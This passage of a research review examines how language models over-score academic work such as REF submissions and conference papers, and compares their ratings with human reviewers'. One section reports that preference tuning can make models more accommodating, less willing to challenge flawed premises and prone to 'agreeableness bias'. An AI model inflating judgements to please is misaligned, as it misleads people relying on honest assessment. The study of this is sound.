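| o3-mini | 2.7 | 3 (72%) | 0.197 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8 | 3 (78%) | 0.133 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.8 | 3 (80%) | 0.177 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.9 | 3 (89%) | 0.092 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 3.0 | 3 (97%) | 0.112 |

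All the models except Llama scored the articles too high, by about half a point to a full point on a scale that spans only two points. None gave the lowest rating to more than about 2% of the articles, although the experts had given it to 35%.

Gemini was by far the harshest model when asked whether to recommend an article, yet it gave 80% of the articles the top rating in the second test. We therefore can't call a model generous or harsh without saying what it was asked.

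The equal thirds also make the offset look smaller than it would be in practice. Of all H1 Connect articles with a single recommendation, 57% are rated "Good" and only 7% "Exceptional". DeepSeek V3.1 gave almost everything a 3, so its mean score would be about 1.5 points too high on a typical sample from the platform.

### How well the scores still rank the work

Scores that are too high can still rank work in roughly the right order. In the study of environment statements, the rank correlation between ChatGPT's scores and the panels' was above 0.6 in 27 of the 34 fields and above 0.7 in 14 of those, reaching 0.79 in sociology. These are the strongest results for any kind of REF material, even though most of the scores were at or near the top of the scale.

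The half points and repeated runs help make this possible. If one of five scores is 3.5 and the rest are 4, a department's average falls to 3.9, which ranks it below a department with only 4s.

The statements also contain many clues to the panels' scores. Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd cite an earlier analysis by Inglis, Gadd and Stokoe, in which the themes of 1,888 statements accounted for about 59% of the variation in those scores, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.77. A model could therefore rank departments well from the themes of their statements, without judging whether their claims are true. It may also use what it has learned about universities' reputations, since the statements name the departments.

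ChatGPT's scores rank departments poorly when too many share the top score. In Clinical Medicine, ChatGPT gave the top score of 4 to 23 of the 31 departments, while the panel gave it to only four. This left 253 of the field's 465 possible pairs of departments tied. The rank correlation was 0.30, which was not statistically significant. With so few departments, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.6.

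Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd repeated the test in Clinical Medicine with a newer model, ChatGPT 5.1. The average fell only from 3.9 to 3.8, and the correlation was still 0.31. The ceiling may not be the only problem, since ChatGPT 4o-mini also failed to rank the field's journal articles in Thelwall and Yaghi's study (correlation −0.12).

The newer ChatGPT 5 reached a rank correlation of 0.82 on the 58 statements from communication, media and library studies, much higher than ChatGPT 4o-mini (0.67) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.69). It also used more of the scale, giving half of the statements an average score of 3.5 or lower, a range that 4o-mini seldom used. ChatGPT 5 mentioned research funding as a weakness in all 29 of these statements, often citing the amount. Its better ranking may come from taking more account of such details as well as from giving fewer top scores.

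The impact reports show more directly that an offset and a ceiling have different effects. Adding the summary to the title raised ChatGPT's offset from 0.22 to 0.61 and the correlation with departmental averages from 0.235 to 0.337, so the scores became less accurate as grades but more useful for ranking. Adding the account of the impact raised the offset by only another 0.14, but the correlation fell to 0.140 because almost every report now had the same score. With the whole report, only about 60 of the 6,220 reports averaged a score other than 4, so the correlation of 0.175 depends entirely on those few.

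Removing the offset would not by itself make a model useful for ranking. Llama's mean rating of the H1 Connect articles was almost exactly right, but only because it rated nearly everything "Very Good". Its rank correlation with the experts was the lowest of the eight models. GPT-5 overrated the articles by half a point but had the highest correlation, which was still weak at 0.239.

Part of that weakness comes from the test. Each reference score was one expert's opinion, and all the articles were good enough for an expert to recommend. The models also gave only one whole-number rating per article, which creates many ties. Wu and colleagues tried ten runs on a sample of 100 articles and found that taking the most common rating made little difference, but this method discards the occasional different ratings that make averaging useful.

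Those occasional answers matter most when a model rarely changes its score. When Langfeldt and colleagues averaged 30 replies per article, Gemini's scores still had a positive rank correlation with the department's levels, though a weaker one than ChatGPT-4o's. They suggest that Gemini therefore needs more repetitions than ChatGPT.

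## How large is the bias in peer review of conference papers and manuscripts?

Unlike most published articles, papers submitted to a conference have not yet passed peer review. Many are weak, so a model that rarely gives low ratings will overrate more of them than it would published articles. In several tests on machine-learning papers, models rated the average paper 1 to 3.5 points higher than human reviewers did, on scales that run up to 10. But some newer models gave ratings close to or below the human ones.

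### Ratings that barely change with quality

Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, drew 50 ICLR 2026 submissions at random, 21 of which the conference accepted. They downloaded the papers before revised versions appeared online, so the language models read the same versions as the human reviewers. OpenAI's GPT-5 and two downloadable models, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, filled in the review form one field at a time, listing strengths and weaknesses before giving an overall score.

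The human ratings averaged 4.3. GPT-5 averaged 6.8, and Llama and Qwen both averaged 7.9.

| Reviewer | Accepted papers | Rejected papers | Difference | Spearman's rho with mean human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 | – |
| GPT-5 | 7.3 | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-VL | 8.0 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | −0.02 |

GPT-5 gave rejected papers a higher average score than the humans gave accepted ones, yet it ranked the papers fairly well. Its correlation of 0.60 is not far below the 0.71 or so that a perfect judge might reach, given how much reviewers disagree. With 50 papers, GPT-5's true correlation could be between about 0.4 and 0.75. Llama's and Qwen's scores showed no sign of distinguishing better papers from worse ones, so subtracting their average bias would make the scores right on average but useless for choosing between papers.

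The models and the human reviewers used different scales. The models could choose any whole number from 1 to 10, with labels in the style of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, while ICLR's reviewers could choose only 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. This mismatch doesn't explain the models' high ratings. On their scale, a 7 means "Accept" and an 8 "Strong Accept", but an ordinary accept at ICLR is an 8, so converting the models' ratings by label would make them even higher. The prompt also told the models to use the two borderline ratings, 4 and 5, sparingly, which may have pushed some middling papers up to a 6.

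In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) found that two multimodal models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, gave ratings that varied almost as little as Llama's. The test used 165 ICLR 2026 papers, most of them in three groups of 50 sorted by average human rating. Humans gave the clear rejections an average of 3.4, the borderline papers 5.4 and the clear accepts 6.8. Given only the text, the models averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group. That is about 3.7 points above the human average for the clear rejections, 1.7 for the borderline papers and 0.3 for the clear accepts.

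Adding the figures raised the scores further. Qwen's averages rose by 0.5 to 0.9 points, to between 7.5 and 8.1, and Pixtral's by 0.1 to 0.2. With the figures, the models also found significantly fewer of the 145 errors that Alharbi had planted in 55 of the papers.

Alharbi also describes a problem that affects many studies of ICLR 2026. The public copy of an accepted paper is the final version, which its authors could improve after the reviews, while that of a rejected paper is the version the reviewers read. A model may therefore be right to rate an accepted paper higher than its reviewers did. But the offset was largest for the clear rejections, where humans and models read the same version. Alharbi recovered the reviewed versions of a few accepted papers from the Internet Archive. Human reviewers had given these an average of 5.6, and Qwen gave them 8.1 when given the figures.

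### Weak papers gain the most

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, tested GPT-5-mini on 991 papers from ICLR 2023 and 450 from NeurIPS 2022. To prevent generous ratings, they gave the model an example paper for each level of the scale, one that all its human reviewers had placed at that level. They also told the model to be critical and to give a rating only to papers better than the example for that rating. The model's ratings still averaged 6.86, while the human reviewers' averaged 5.70.

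The bias was largest for weak papers. For ICLR papers with a human average of 3.5, the model's ratings were 2.48 points higher on average, while for papers with a human average of 7.5, they were 0.34 points lower. Sorting papers by their human ratings exaggerates this pattern because those ratings are noisy. If two reviewers' ratings correlate at 0.2, the noise would account for about 1 of the 2.48 points.

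Zhu and colleagues also report that the model rated 479 of 500 rejected ICLR papers as acceptable. This figure overstates the problem, because they counted any rating of 5 or more as acceptable, and at ICLR a 5 means just below the acceptance threshold. Based on the overall share of 5s, at least 325 of the rejected papers, or about two thirds, would still have passed with a cutoff of 6.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. GPT-4o wrote complete reviews of 540 ICLR 2025 papers, with no instruction to be lenient or harsh. Nearly all its ratings fell between 6 and 7, however good or bad the paper was. The researchers avoided GPT-5 because its training data might have included the papers' real reviews.

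On average, GPT-4o rated papers with little sign of AI-written text 1.6 points higher than humans did, and papers with clearer signs 2.2 points higher. Among accepted papers, its ratings were about 0.7 points too high for both kinds. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the papers written with AI help were weaker on average, and that GPT-4o overrated weak papers whoever wrote them. *LLM-REVal* (2025) does report a preference for machine-written papers in other models.

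### Human reviewers who use AI

Reviews that people write with AI help are only slightly more generous than reviews written without it. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on all 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024. They estimate that reviewers used AI for at least 15.8% of the reviews. The AI-assisted reviews gave ratings 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers.

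Sharma and colleagues used a different detection method on reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025, and found that AI-assisted reviews gave scores about 0.25 points higher than human reviews. In both studies, the AI-assisted reviews were more lenient mainly toward weak papers. Russo Latona and colleagues found a difference of 0.45 points for papers that another reviewer had given the lowest possible rating. Among accepted papers with little AI-written text, Sharma and colleagues found that AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.05 points lower than human reviews.

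A small difference can still determine whether a borderline paper is accepted. Russo Latona and colleagues paired papers on similar topics that had the same human ratings apart from one review, which was AI-assisted for one paper and human for the other. The papers with the AI-assisted review were accepted 3.1 percentage points more often. For papers whose other ratings averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points.

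We can't be sure that AI caused this leniency, because reviewers chose whether to use it. Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers, but not between reviewers. Those who used AI may have had less time or expertise, and might have been more lenient even without it.

It is also unclear why AI-assisted reviews are so much less generous than the reviews GPT-4o wrote alone. Reviewers may lower the rating a model suggests, or they may choose the rating themselves and use AI only to write up their comments. A detector can't distinguish these cases.

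AI may also influence the next step, the metareview, in which a senior reviewer called an area chair weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. Sharma and colleagues found signs of substantial AI help in up to 49% of the metareviews for ICLR 2025. Across the 2024 and 2025 conferences, papers with an AI-assisted metareview had about 24% higher odds of acceptance than similarly rated papers without one.

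GPT-4o was too generous when it rated papers, but too harsh when it wrote metareviews alone. Working from the human reviews of 230 papers, it accepted 19% of the papers, while the conference had accepted 47%. The conference had also accepted every paper that GPT-4o accepted.

### Models close to the human ratings

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* reports a very different result for ICLR 2026. The researchers took 100 rejected papers, 100 accepted as posters and 100 chosen for oral presentation, the conference's highest distinction, and matched the three groups by topic. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed every paper once. The prompt contained ICLR's advice to reviewers and its rating scale, and did not ask the models to be strict.

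The table shows the median rating for each group of papers. A paper's human rating is the average of its reviewers' ratings.

| Decision | Humans | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 4.0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Poster | 5.33 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Oral | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude did not differ significantly from the human reviewers on rejected papers or posters, but they rated oral papers lower than the humans did. Gemini rated all three groups higher. It gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8, the ICLR score for a good paper that should be accepted.

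The two models may not have matched the humans exactly, even though the difference wasn't significant. Their median for posters is two thirds of a point higher than the humans', although the models could give only even scores, while the human averages could fall between them. Still, these ratings are far from the 6.4 and 8.0 that GPT-5 and Llama averaged on rejected papers from the same conference.

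GPT-5.4 and Claude may have been stricter than the table suggests. Because of regression to the mean, a new panel of humans would probably rate the rejected papers a little higher than the original reviewers did, and the oral papers somewhat lower. The models' lower ratings for the oral papers are therefore not necessarily a fault, but neither model rated the rejected papers higher, as a new panel probably would.

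All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none rated oral papers significantly higher than posters. Human reviewers did rate orals higher, partly because their ratings had helped decide which papers became orals. The human reviewers gave both 0s and 10s, but no model gave either, so even GPT-5.4 and Claude, which avoided most of the positive bias, used a narrower part of the scale.

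Other tests also found models that did not overrate papers. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, GPT-5.4 rated ICLR 2023 papers 0.45 points lower than human reviewers did, and ICLR 2025 papers 0.54 points lower. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini rated papers too low at all three conferences in the study.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) compared three models with human reviewers on 504 ICLR 2026 papers. For each paper, the researchers set one human review aside and measured how far its rating and each model's rating were from the average rating in the remaining reviews. Converted to ICLR's scale of 0 to 10, the typical distance was 1.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.7 for the human reviewer, 1.9 for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

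These distances don't show whether the models were too generous or too harsh. Claude's small distance also doesn't make it a better judge than a human, because ratings near the average are rarely far from anyone's. Its ratings did contain some information about quality. Given a random accepted paper and a random rejected one, Claude would rate the accepted one higher about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

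### Why the results differ

The bias depends heavily on the model. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* gave 12 models the same 898 papers and essentially the same prompt, adapted only to each conference's rating scale. Most rated the papers too high. On ICLR 2025 papers, Llama-3.3-70B's ratings were 1.81 points above the human average, while GPT-5.4's were 0.54 below it.

Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, found a similar spread in scores at a conference they organised for papers written mainly by AI. Three models, given identical instructions, rated all 253 complete submissions on a scale from 1 to 6. The average score was 2.30 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.23 from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

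Human experts rated only the 79 papers with the highest average scores from the models. On these papers, GPT-5's ratings differed from the experts' by 0.91 on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. Choosing papers by their model scores tends to make the models look too generous. But this selection can't explain why Gemini's average was almost two points higher than GPT-5's across all submissions.

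Still, the same model's bias can vary between studies. GPT-5 was the harshest of the three models at this conference, yet it rated the ICLR papers in Fichtl and colleagues' study 2.5 points too high. The two studies used different papers, rating scales and instructions. Bianchi and colleagues had also repeatedly revised their instructions, using older ICLR papers, to make the models' ratings correlate better with human ones.

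Changing the prompt alone can move the average rating by more than a point. Zhu and colleagues tried three versions of their prompt on the same ICLR papers, and we can calculate the averages from the share of papers they report at each rating. GPT-5-mini averaged 7.3 without the example papers and 6.8 with them. It averaged 5.8 when the prompt told it to act as the most critical reviewer on the committee and assume that most submissions were mediocre or flawed. GPT-5.4 and Claude were given a neutral prompt, so strict instructions can't explain why they came close to the human ratings.

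The choice of papers matters because models overrate weak papers most. GPT-4o's offset fell from at least 1.6 points on ICLR 2025 submissions to about 0.7 when Sharma and colleagues used only accepted papers. The ICLR 2025 sample in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* was balanced across four outcomes, three of which were forms of acceptance, so about three quarters of its papers were accepted, compared with only 39% of the ICLR 2026 submissions that had a decision. Most of the 12 models would probably look more generous on an ordinary set of submissions than they did in that study.

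Differences between samples can't explain the whole disagreement. For rejected ICLR 2026 papers alone, scores from Llama 4 Scout averaged 8.0 and those from GPT-5 averaged 6.4, while scores from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had a median of 4.

The effect of the rating scale is harder to judge. GPT-5.4 and Claude chose from ICLR's six labelled ratings, which place the acceptance threshold between 4 and 6. The models in Fichtl and colleagues' and Alharbi's studies could give any whole number from 1 to 10. A clearly marked threshold might lead a model to give more ratings just below it. To test this, researchers would have to give one model the same papers on both scales, but none of the three studies did so. The model and the prompt both have large effects, but we can't say how much of the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 is due to the newer model and how much to the scale and wording of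 the prompt.

### Journal manuscripts

There is much less evidence on journal manuscripts. *Nature Communications*, for example, publishes its reviewers' reports on accepted papers, but these reports contain no numerical ratings, and the journal does not publish the papers it rejects.

Fichtl and colleagues counted phrases of praise, such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution", in reviews of 31 manuscripts that the journal later published. At least one such phrase appeared in 30 of Llama's 31 reviews, 22 of Qwen's and 3 of GPT-5's, compared with 20 of 96 human reviews. GPT-5 used these phrases less often than the human reviewers did, although its reviews were more than twice as long. Because the phrases measure a review's tone and not its rating, we can't infer that GPT-5 would give journal manuscripts low scores.

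In *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini reviewed ten articles from the journal *PNAS* many thousands of times, with different invented authors. It recommended rejection about 7% of the time. This low rate doesn't show that the model was too lenient, because *PNAS* had already published all ten articles and the study had no human ratings for comparison.

The study found that naming a manuscript's author lowered the model's rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points, and that the model gave lower scores when the named author came from a less prestigious university. Alharbi found no such effect with Qwen and Pixtral on conference papers.

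## Why do language models give high scores?

Researchers have suggested several causes, including how grading tasks are set up and how models are trained. Few of these suggestions are based on experiments. They also have to account for exceptions such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which gave rejected ICLR papers about the same scores as human reviewers did.

### What uncertainty can explain

Difficulty judging an article's quality can explain why a model's scores are close together, but not why they are high. Suppose a well-calibrated guesser sees only abstracts, and gives each article the average human score of all articles with similar abstracts. Half the abstracts look promising, and those articles average 5.5. The rest average 4.5. The guesser uses only these two scores, so its scores are much closer together than the human scores, but both sets have a mean of 5. The means match however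 we group the abstracts, because the average of the group averages, weighted by group size, is the overall mean. If the abstracts contained no information about quality, the guesser would give every article a 5.

This guesser still overrates weak articles. An article that humans scored 3 gets at least 4.5, and one that they scored 7 gets at most 5.5. High scores for weak articles therefore don't show that a model is generous unless its average for the whole set is also too high.

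The standard deviation of the calibrated guesser's scores is r times that of the human scores, where r is the correlation between the two. *GUIDE* (2025) reports a variance of 1.46 for human reviewers' ratings and 0.10 to 0.26 for the models', so the models' standard deviations were 26% to 42% of the human one. A calibrated guesser whose scores had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.42 with the human ratings would show the same compression. But uncertainty alone can't explain why every model's average was also above the human average of 5.13.

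Uncertainty could raise a model's average score if the model gave the most likely rating instead of the expected (mean) rating. In Sharma and colleagues' ICLR data, human ratings of papers with little AI-written text averaged 5.12, but the most common rating was 6. A model that always answered 6 would score these papers almost 0.9 points too high on average, which is much less than GPT-4o's offset of at least 1.6.

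A tendency to score near the middle of the scale explains even less. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which models avoided extreme ratings. But the middle of a scale from 1 to 10 is 5.5, only about 0.4 above that human average, and many models give mostly 7s and 8s. On the REF scale the middle is 2.5, so scoring closer to it would usually make scores too low.

A model may also overestimate the rating an average paper gets. *OpenReviewer* (2024) reports that general-purpose models gave papers average ratings of 6.9 to 8.1 out of 10, while a model trained on expert reviews averaged 5.4, the same as human reviewers. Reviews contain both criticisms and ratings, so we can't tell whether the trained model learned to find more faults or only how reviewers usually rate an ordinary paper.

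### Judging each item alone

REF panels grade all the departments in a field and can compare them, but a model is usually given one item per request. Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd suggest that this difference contributed to the ceiling in Clinical Medicine, where most departments are well funded. The panel could reserve its top grade for the best of them, but ChatGPT had no other departments to compare each one with.

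*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) offers a similar explanation for high ratings of chatbot answers. The researchers took pairs of answers in which earlier judges had preferred one, and asked 12 models to rate each answer separately. Some models rated even the rejected answers between 7 and 8 out of 10 on average. The researchers suggest that most answers look strong in isolation. However, a rejected answer may deserve a 7, since it was only judged worse than one other answer.

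If models score papers too high because they see each one alone, showing them several papers together should reduce the error. Huang and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, using GPT-4o-mini on the titles and abstracts of 232 ICLR 2025 submissions. Human reviewers had given these submissions an average score of 5.16.

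| How the model judged the papers | Offset | Spearman's rho with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | +2.13 | 0.42 |
| In random groups of five | +1.98 | 0.39 |
| One at a time, alongside three similar papers and their scores | +2.51 | 0.37 |
| In pairs, with ratings updated after each comparison (Elo) | +0.67 | 0.41 |
| In pairs, as a Swiss tournament | +0.04 | 0.08 |

Grouping the papers barely changed the offset. The offset grew when the model was given scored examples, even though they came from a set with an average score of 5.14 and should have shown the model that an ordinary paper gets about a 5.

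Comparing papers in pairs seems to work much better, but most of the improvement may come from how Huang and Zhou turned the results into scores. They gave the top paper a 10 and the bottom paper a 1 and placed the others in between, which tends to put the average near the middle of the scale. The Swiss tournament had almost no offset even though its ranking was hardly better than chance.

Isolation therefore explains little of GPT-4o-mini's offset, though this is a small model from 2024, and a larger set of papers might have had more effect than a group of five. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also rated papers separately in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, so isolation alone can't be enough to cause an offset.

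### Taking authors' claims at face value

Authors describe their work favourably. A model that based its scores on their descriptions would overrate weak papers most, because authors can describe a weak paper as favourably as a strong one.

*Are We There Yet?* (2024) found that models could give a paper similar ratings whether they saw all of it or only its title, abstract and introduction. The models' reviews also matched authors' disclosed limitations 4.5 times as closely as human reviews did. Both results suggest that the models relied on the authors' account of their work. Giving models the full text may not help, since doing so raised the average scores of journal articles.

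Humans have this problem too. Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd cite an official review of the 2014 REF, in which panels found it hard to separate the quality of a research environment from the quality of the writing about it.

The clearest experimental evidence is that models give higher scores to papers written more confidently. In *Style over Substance?*, Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 ICLR papers, with instructions to preserve the scientific content. Six models then reviewed both versions. All six gave the confident versions higher average ratings, by between 0.1 points (GPT-5.5) and 0.8 points (GLM-4.7). Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated 21% of the papers above the acceptance threshold only in the confident version, and 2.8% only in the cautious one.

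The models mostly penalised caution. All six rated the cautious versions below the originals, but only two rated the confident versions significantly above the originals. The cautious versions contained about nine times as many hedging expressions as the originals, and a reader might reasonably take so much hedging as a sign of weaker evidence.

These effects are also too small to explain the largest offsets. Qwen3-VL gave even the cautious versions an average rating of 7.7, while GPT-5.5 gave the confident versions an average of only 3.6. Confident wording can move a paper across the acceptance threshold, but the choice of model affects the average rating much more.

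*LLM-REVal* compared papers about the risks and failures of AI systems with papers that proposed new methods and had the same human scores. Three models rated the papers about risks and failures 0.3 to 0.5 points lower. Models may treat a paper's negative subject matter as a weakness, which would be another way of reacting to its tone.

### Training on human approval

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then train it on examples of instructions and good answers (instruction tuning) and adjust it towards the answers people prefer (preference tuning). If people prefer encouraging answers, preference tuning could make a model less likely to give low grades. However, there is no direct evidence that preference tuning raises grades for academic work.

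The closest evidence comes from *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which compared four small models with their tuned versions on tasks such as rating translations and grammar corrections from 0 to 9. The original models gave varied scores, but the tuned models' scores often clustered around 8, even where the human scores were distributed differently. Tuning still improved the correlation with human scores in most of the translation tests.

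The study did not test instruction tuning and preference tuning separately, so it can't show which one caused the clustering. The untuned models' scores may also have varied only because those models followed the instructions poorly. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports this problem in three tasks, including peer review. The untuned model could not reliably score real items above scrambled text, so comparing it with its tuned version could not isolate how tuning had changed its standards.

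*Dual Optimal* (2026) avoided the problem by starting with a version of Tulu 2 that had already learned to follow instructions. After preference tuning, the model was more accommodating and less willing to challenge flawed premises. This supports the first half of the explanation, but the study did not measure grades. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) uses the term "agreeableness bias" for models that reliably accept correct answers but often fail to reject wrong ones. The term doesn't establish the cause of this pattern.

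Other results don't fit a general tendency towards positive answers:

- *OptimismBench* (2026) compared 11 models with their tuned versions on forecasting questions, and found that tuning made the Qwen models less optimistic.
- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study in which language models graded essays lower than humans did.
- Fichtl and colleagues found phrases of strong praise in 47 of Llama's 50 ICLR reviews but only 21 of Qwen's, although both models' ratings averaged 7.9. A flattering tone and a high grade can therefore occur separately.

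GPT-4o's harsh metareviews are harder to interpret. The model was working from reviewers' comments, so it may have agreed with their criticisms as readily as it had agreed with the authors' claims.

Tuning might also make models tend to give particular scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the chatbot answers it rated, while Mistral Small tended to give a 4. If a model tends to give one score, its offset depends on how far that score is above or below the human average. This could explain why models trained in broadly similar ways have such different offsets.

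### Long words and long abstracts

Models may also reward features of the writing that have little to do with the research. In *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) examined the abstracts of 99,277 journal articles submitted to REF 2021. They averaged scores from three versions of ChatGPT and correlated the averages with the length and complexity of each abstract. Their main measure of complexity, the Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level, uses words per sentence and syllables per word to estimate the years of schooling a reader needs.

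| Feature of the abstract | ChatGPT scores: fields with a significant correlation | Departmental REF averages: fields with a significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level | 23 positive, 1 negative | 9 positive, 6 negative |
| Number of words | 22 positive, 7 negative | 3 positive, 12 negative |

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because departmental averages weaken correlations. But Kousha and Thelwall also had human scores for 500 individual articles in each of six health and life science fields, and complexity was again more strongly related to ChatGPT's scores than to the human ones. In Clinical Medicine the correlation was 0.329 for ChatGPT and 0.124 for the human scores. The human scores all came from Thelwall, so they contain more random error than ChatGPT's averages, and this also weakens their correlations. Random error can't explain why the human and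 ChatGPT correlations sometimes have opposite signs, as they often do for abstract length.

Even so, ChatGPT may favour technical studies, which need technical words, rather than the words themselves. Conflicting results for abstract length also suggest that ChatGPT may not be responding to the language itself. In Clinical Medicine, Kousha and Thelwall found that longer abstracts got lower ChatGPT scores, with a correlation of −0.311. In a broader sample of 117,650 journal articles from 26 fields, *Research evaluation with ChatGPT* (Thelwall and Kurt, 2024) found that longer abstracts had higher scores in every field, including medicine, after allowing for publication year and the first author's country.

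The two studies found opposite results for medicine, which should not happen if ChatGPT simply rewarded length. Differences in the kinds of article sampled are a more likely explanation. Thelwall and Kurt suggest that better journals may allow longer abstracts, and that some short abstracts belong to short communications rather than full articles. Length, year and country together explained only about 12% of the variation in ChatGPT's scores.

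*Style over Substance?* partly tests this in an experiment. Claude Opus 5 also rewrote the 504 papers with a wider or narrower range of vocabulary and sentence structures, imitating differences between native and non-native academic English. The average ratings of the two versions differed by at most 0.1 points. But the rewriting changed a standard measure of text complexity only slightly, from 16.8 to 17.4, so larger differences in complexity could still affect ratings.

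Even if a model were proven to prefer complex language, that would not necessarily explain why its average score is too high. A correlation between complex language and scores only shows which articles score higher than others. The preference would raise the average only if it led the model to give academic writing in general more credit than human experts do.

### A liking for machine-written text

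*LLM-REVal* tested whether models prefer papers written by other models. It paired each of 100 human-written ICLR submissions with a paper on the same topic written by a system built on DeepSeek models. The system invented plausible results instead of running experiments, with a limit on how large the improvements could be. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the machine-written papers 0.14 to 0.33 points higher on average than the human-written ones.

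Human judges did not share this preference. The researchers chose the 15 pairs in which the models favoured the machine-written paper most, and asked two people to compare each pair without knowing who had written the papers. The judges preferred the human paper in 17 of the 30 comparisons (56.7%) and the machine-written one in 10 (33.3%), with three ties. Chance could easily explain their preference for human papers, and choosing the most extreme pairs made disagreement with the models more likely.

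In a separate test, human papers' average rating rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after a model polished 40% of the text. Polishing may have made the papers clearer, so the increase isn't necessarily evidence of bias. The machine-written papers had higher Flesch–Kincaid levels than the human ones, so a preference for machine-written text and a preference for complex language could be partly the same.

Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that real reviews show little favouritism towards AI-written text. AI-assisted reviews raised scores by 0.38 points more for papers with signs of AI-written text than for other papers. When the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, this difference fell to 0.10 points and was not statistically significant.

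A preference for machine-written text also can't explain why models overrate papers written by people. On its own, it might even lower their scores. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a model rated feedback written by teaching assistants lower than human raters did, and machine-written feedback higher. In *LLM-REVal*, GPT-5.5 preferred the machine-written papers but scored the human ones almost the same as their ICLR reviewers had, with an average of 5.44 compared with 5.41 (calculated from the study's figures).

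*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) separates how generously a model scores in general from how much it favours its own output. Eleven models that can process images each graded conversations produced by all eleven. The researchers adjusted the scores for each judge's average generosity and each conversational model's average quality, then measured self-preference by what remained in the scores models gave their own conversations. Self-preference averaged 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, while the judges' general generosity differed by up to 32 points.

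### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The evidence that ChatGPT rewards complex or long abstracts is correlational, and so is the evidence linking isolated judgements to the Clinical Medicine ceiling. The tests of grouping and confident wording are experiments, but they cover only part of each explanation. To separate the causes, researchers would have to change one thing at a time and measure its effect on the average score as well as the ranking.

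| Possible cause | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Judging items alone | Score the same papers separately and in large sets from one field, using the same scale without rescaling |
| Accepting authors' claims | Remove or weaken the evidence but keep the claims, then tone down the claims but keep the evidence |
| Training on approval | Score the same papers before and after preference tuning of a model that already follows instructions |
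| Complex or long abstracts | Rewrite abstracts to be simpler or shorter without removing information |
| Machine-written text | Have a model and a human editor improve the same papers, and match the versions for clarity |

Reversing the scale, so that 1 is the best grade and 10 the worst, would help to show whether a model gives high scores because it overrates the work or because it tends to use certain numbers. A model that overrates the work would switch to low numbers, while one that tends to use 8 would keep giving 8s, which would now be poor grades.

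Human reviewers would also need to score the altered papers. If weaker evidence lowered the model's scores by half a point and the humans' by two points, the offset would grow by 1.5 points, even though the model's scores had reflected the change. If simpler wording lowered both by half a point, the offset would stay the same, so complex language would not be its cause.

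## What can be changed before the model gives its score?

A correction formula gives the same corrected score to any two articles with the same raw score. When ChatGPT 4o-mini read whole impact reports, it gave 99% of them a 4 in every run. Lowering all those 4s to the reference mean of 3.24 would remove the offset but leave the reports tied. The model has to provide the information about which reports are better, so it makes sense to look for more informative raw scores before correcting them. Researchers have tried changing the instructions, the text the model reads, and the way they turn its replies into a score.

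### Stricter instructions

Kousha and Thelwall wrote four stricter versions of their instructions for scoring impact reports, because the REF's own guidelines had produced so many 4s. Each version kept the changes made in the version before it:

- They replaced the REF's labels for impact with its labels for publications, so that a 4 required "world leading" instead of "outstanding" impacts.
- They told ChatGPT that it was a "very strict" academic expert.
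- They allowed half points, hoping that some 4s would become 3.5s.
- They asked for a score without an explanation.

ChatGPT scored the title and summary of all 6,220 reports five times with each version.

| Instructions | Mean raw score | Offset | Correlation with departmental averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| REF guidelines | 3.852 | +0.61 | 0.337 |
| Grades reworded | 3.744 | +0.50 | 0.348 |
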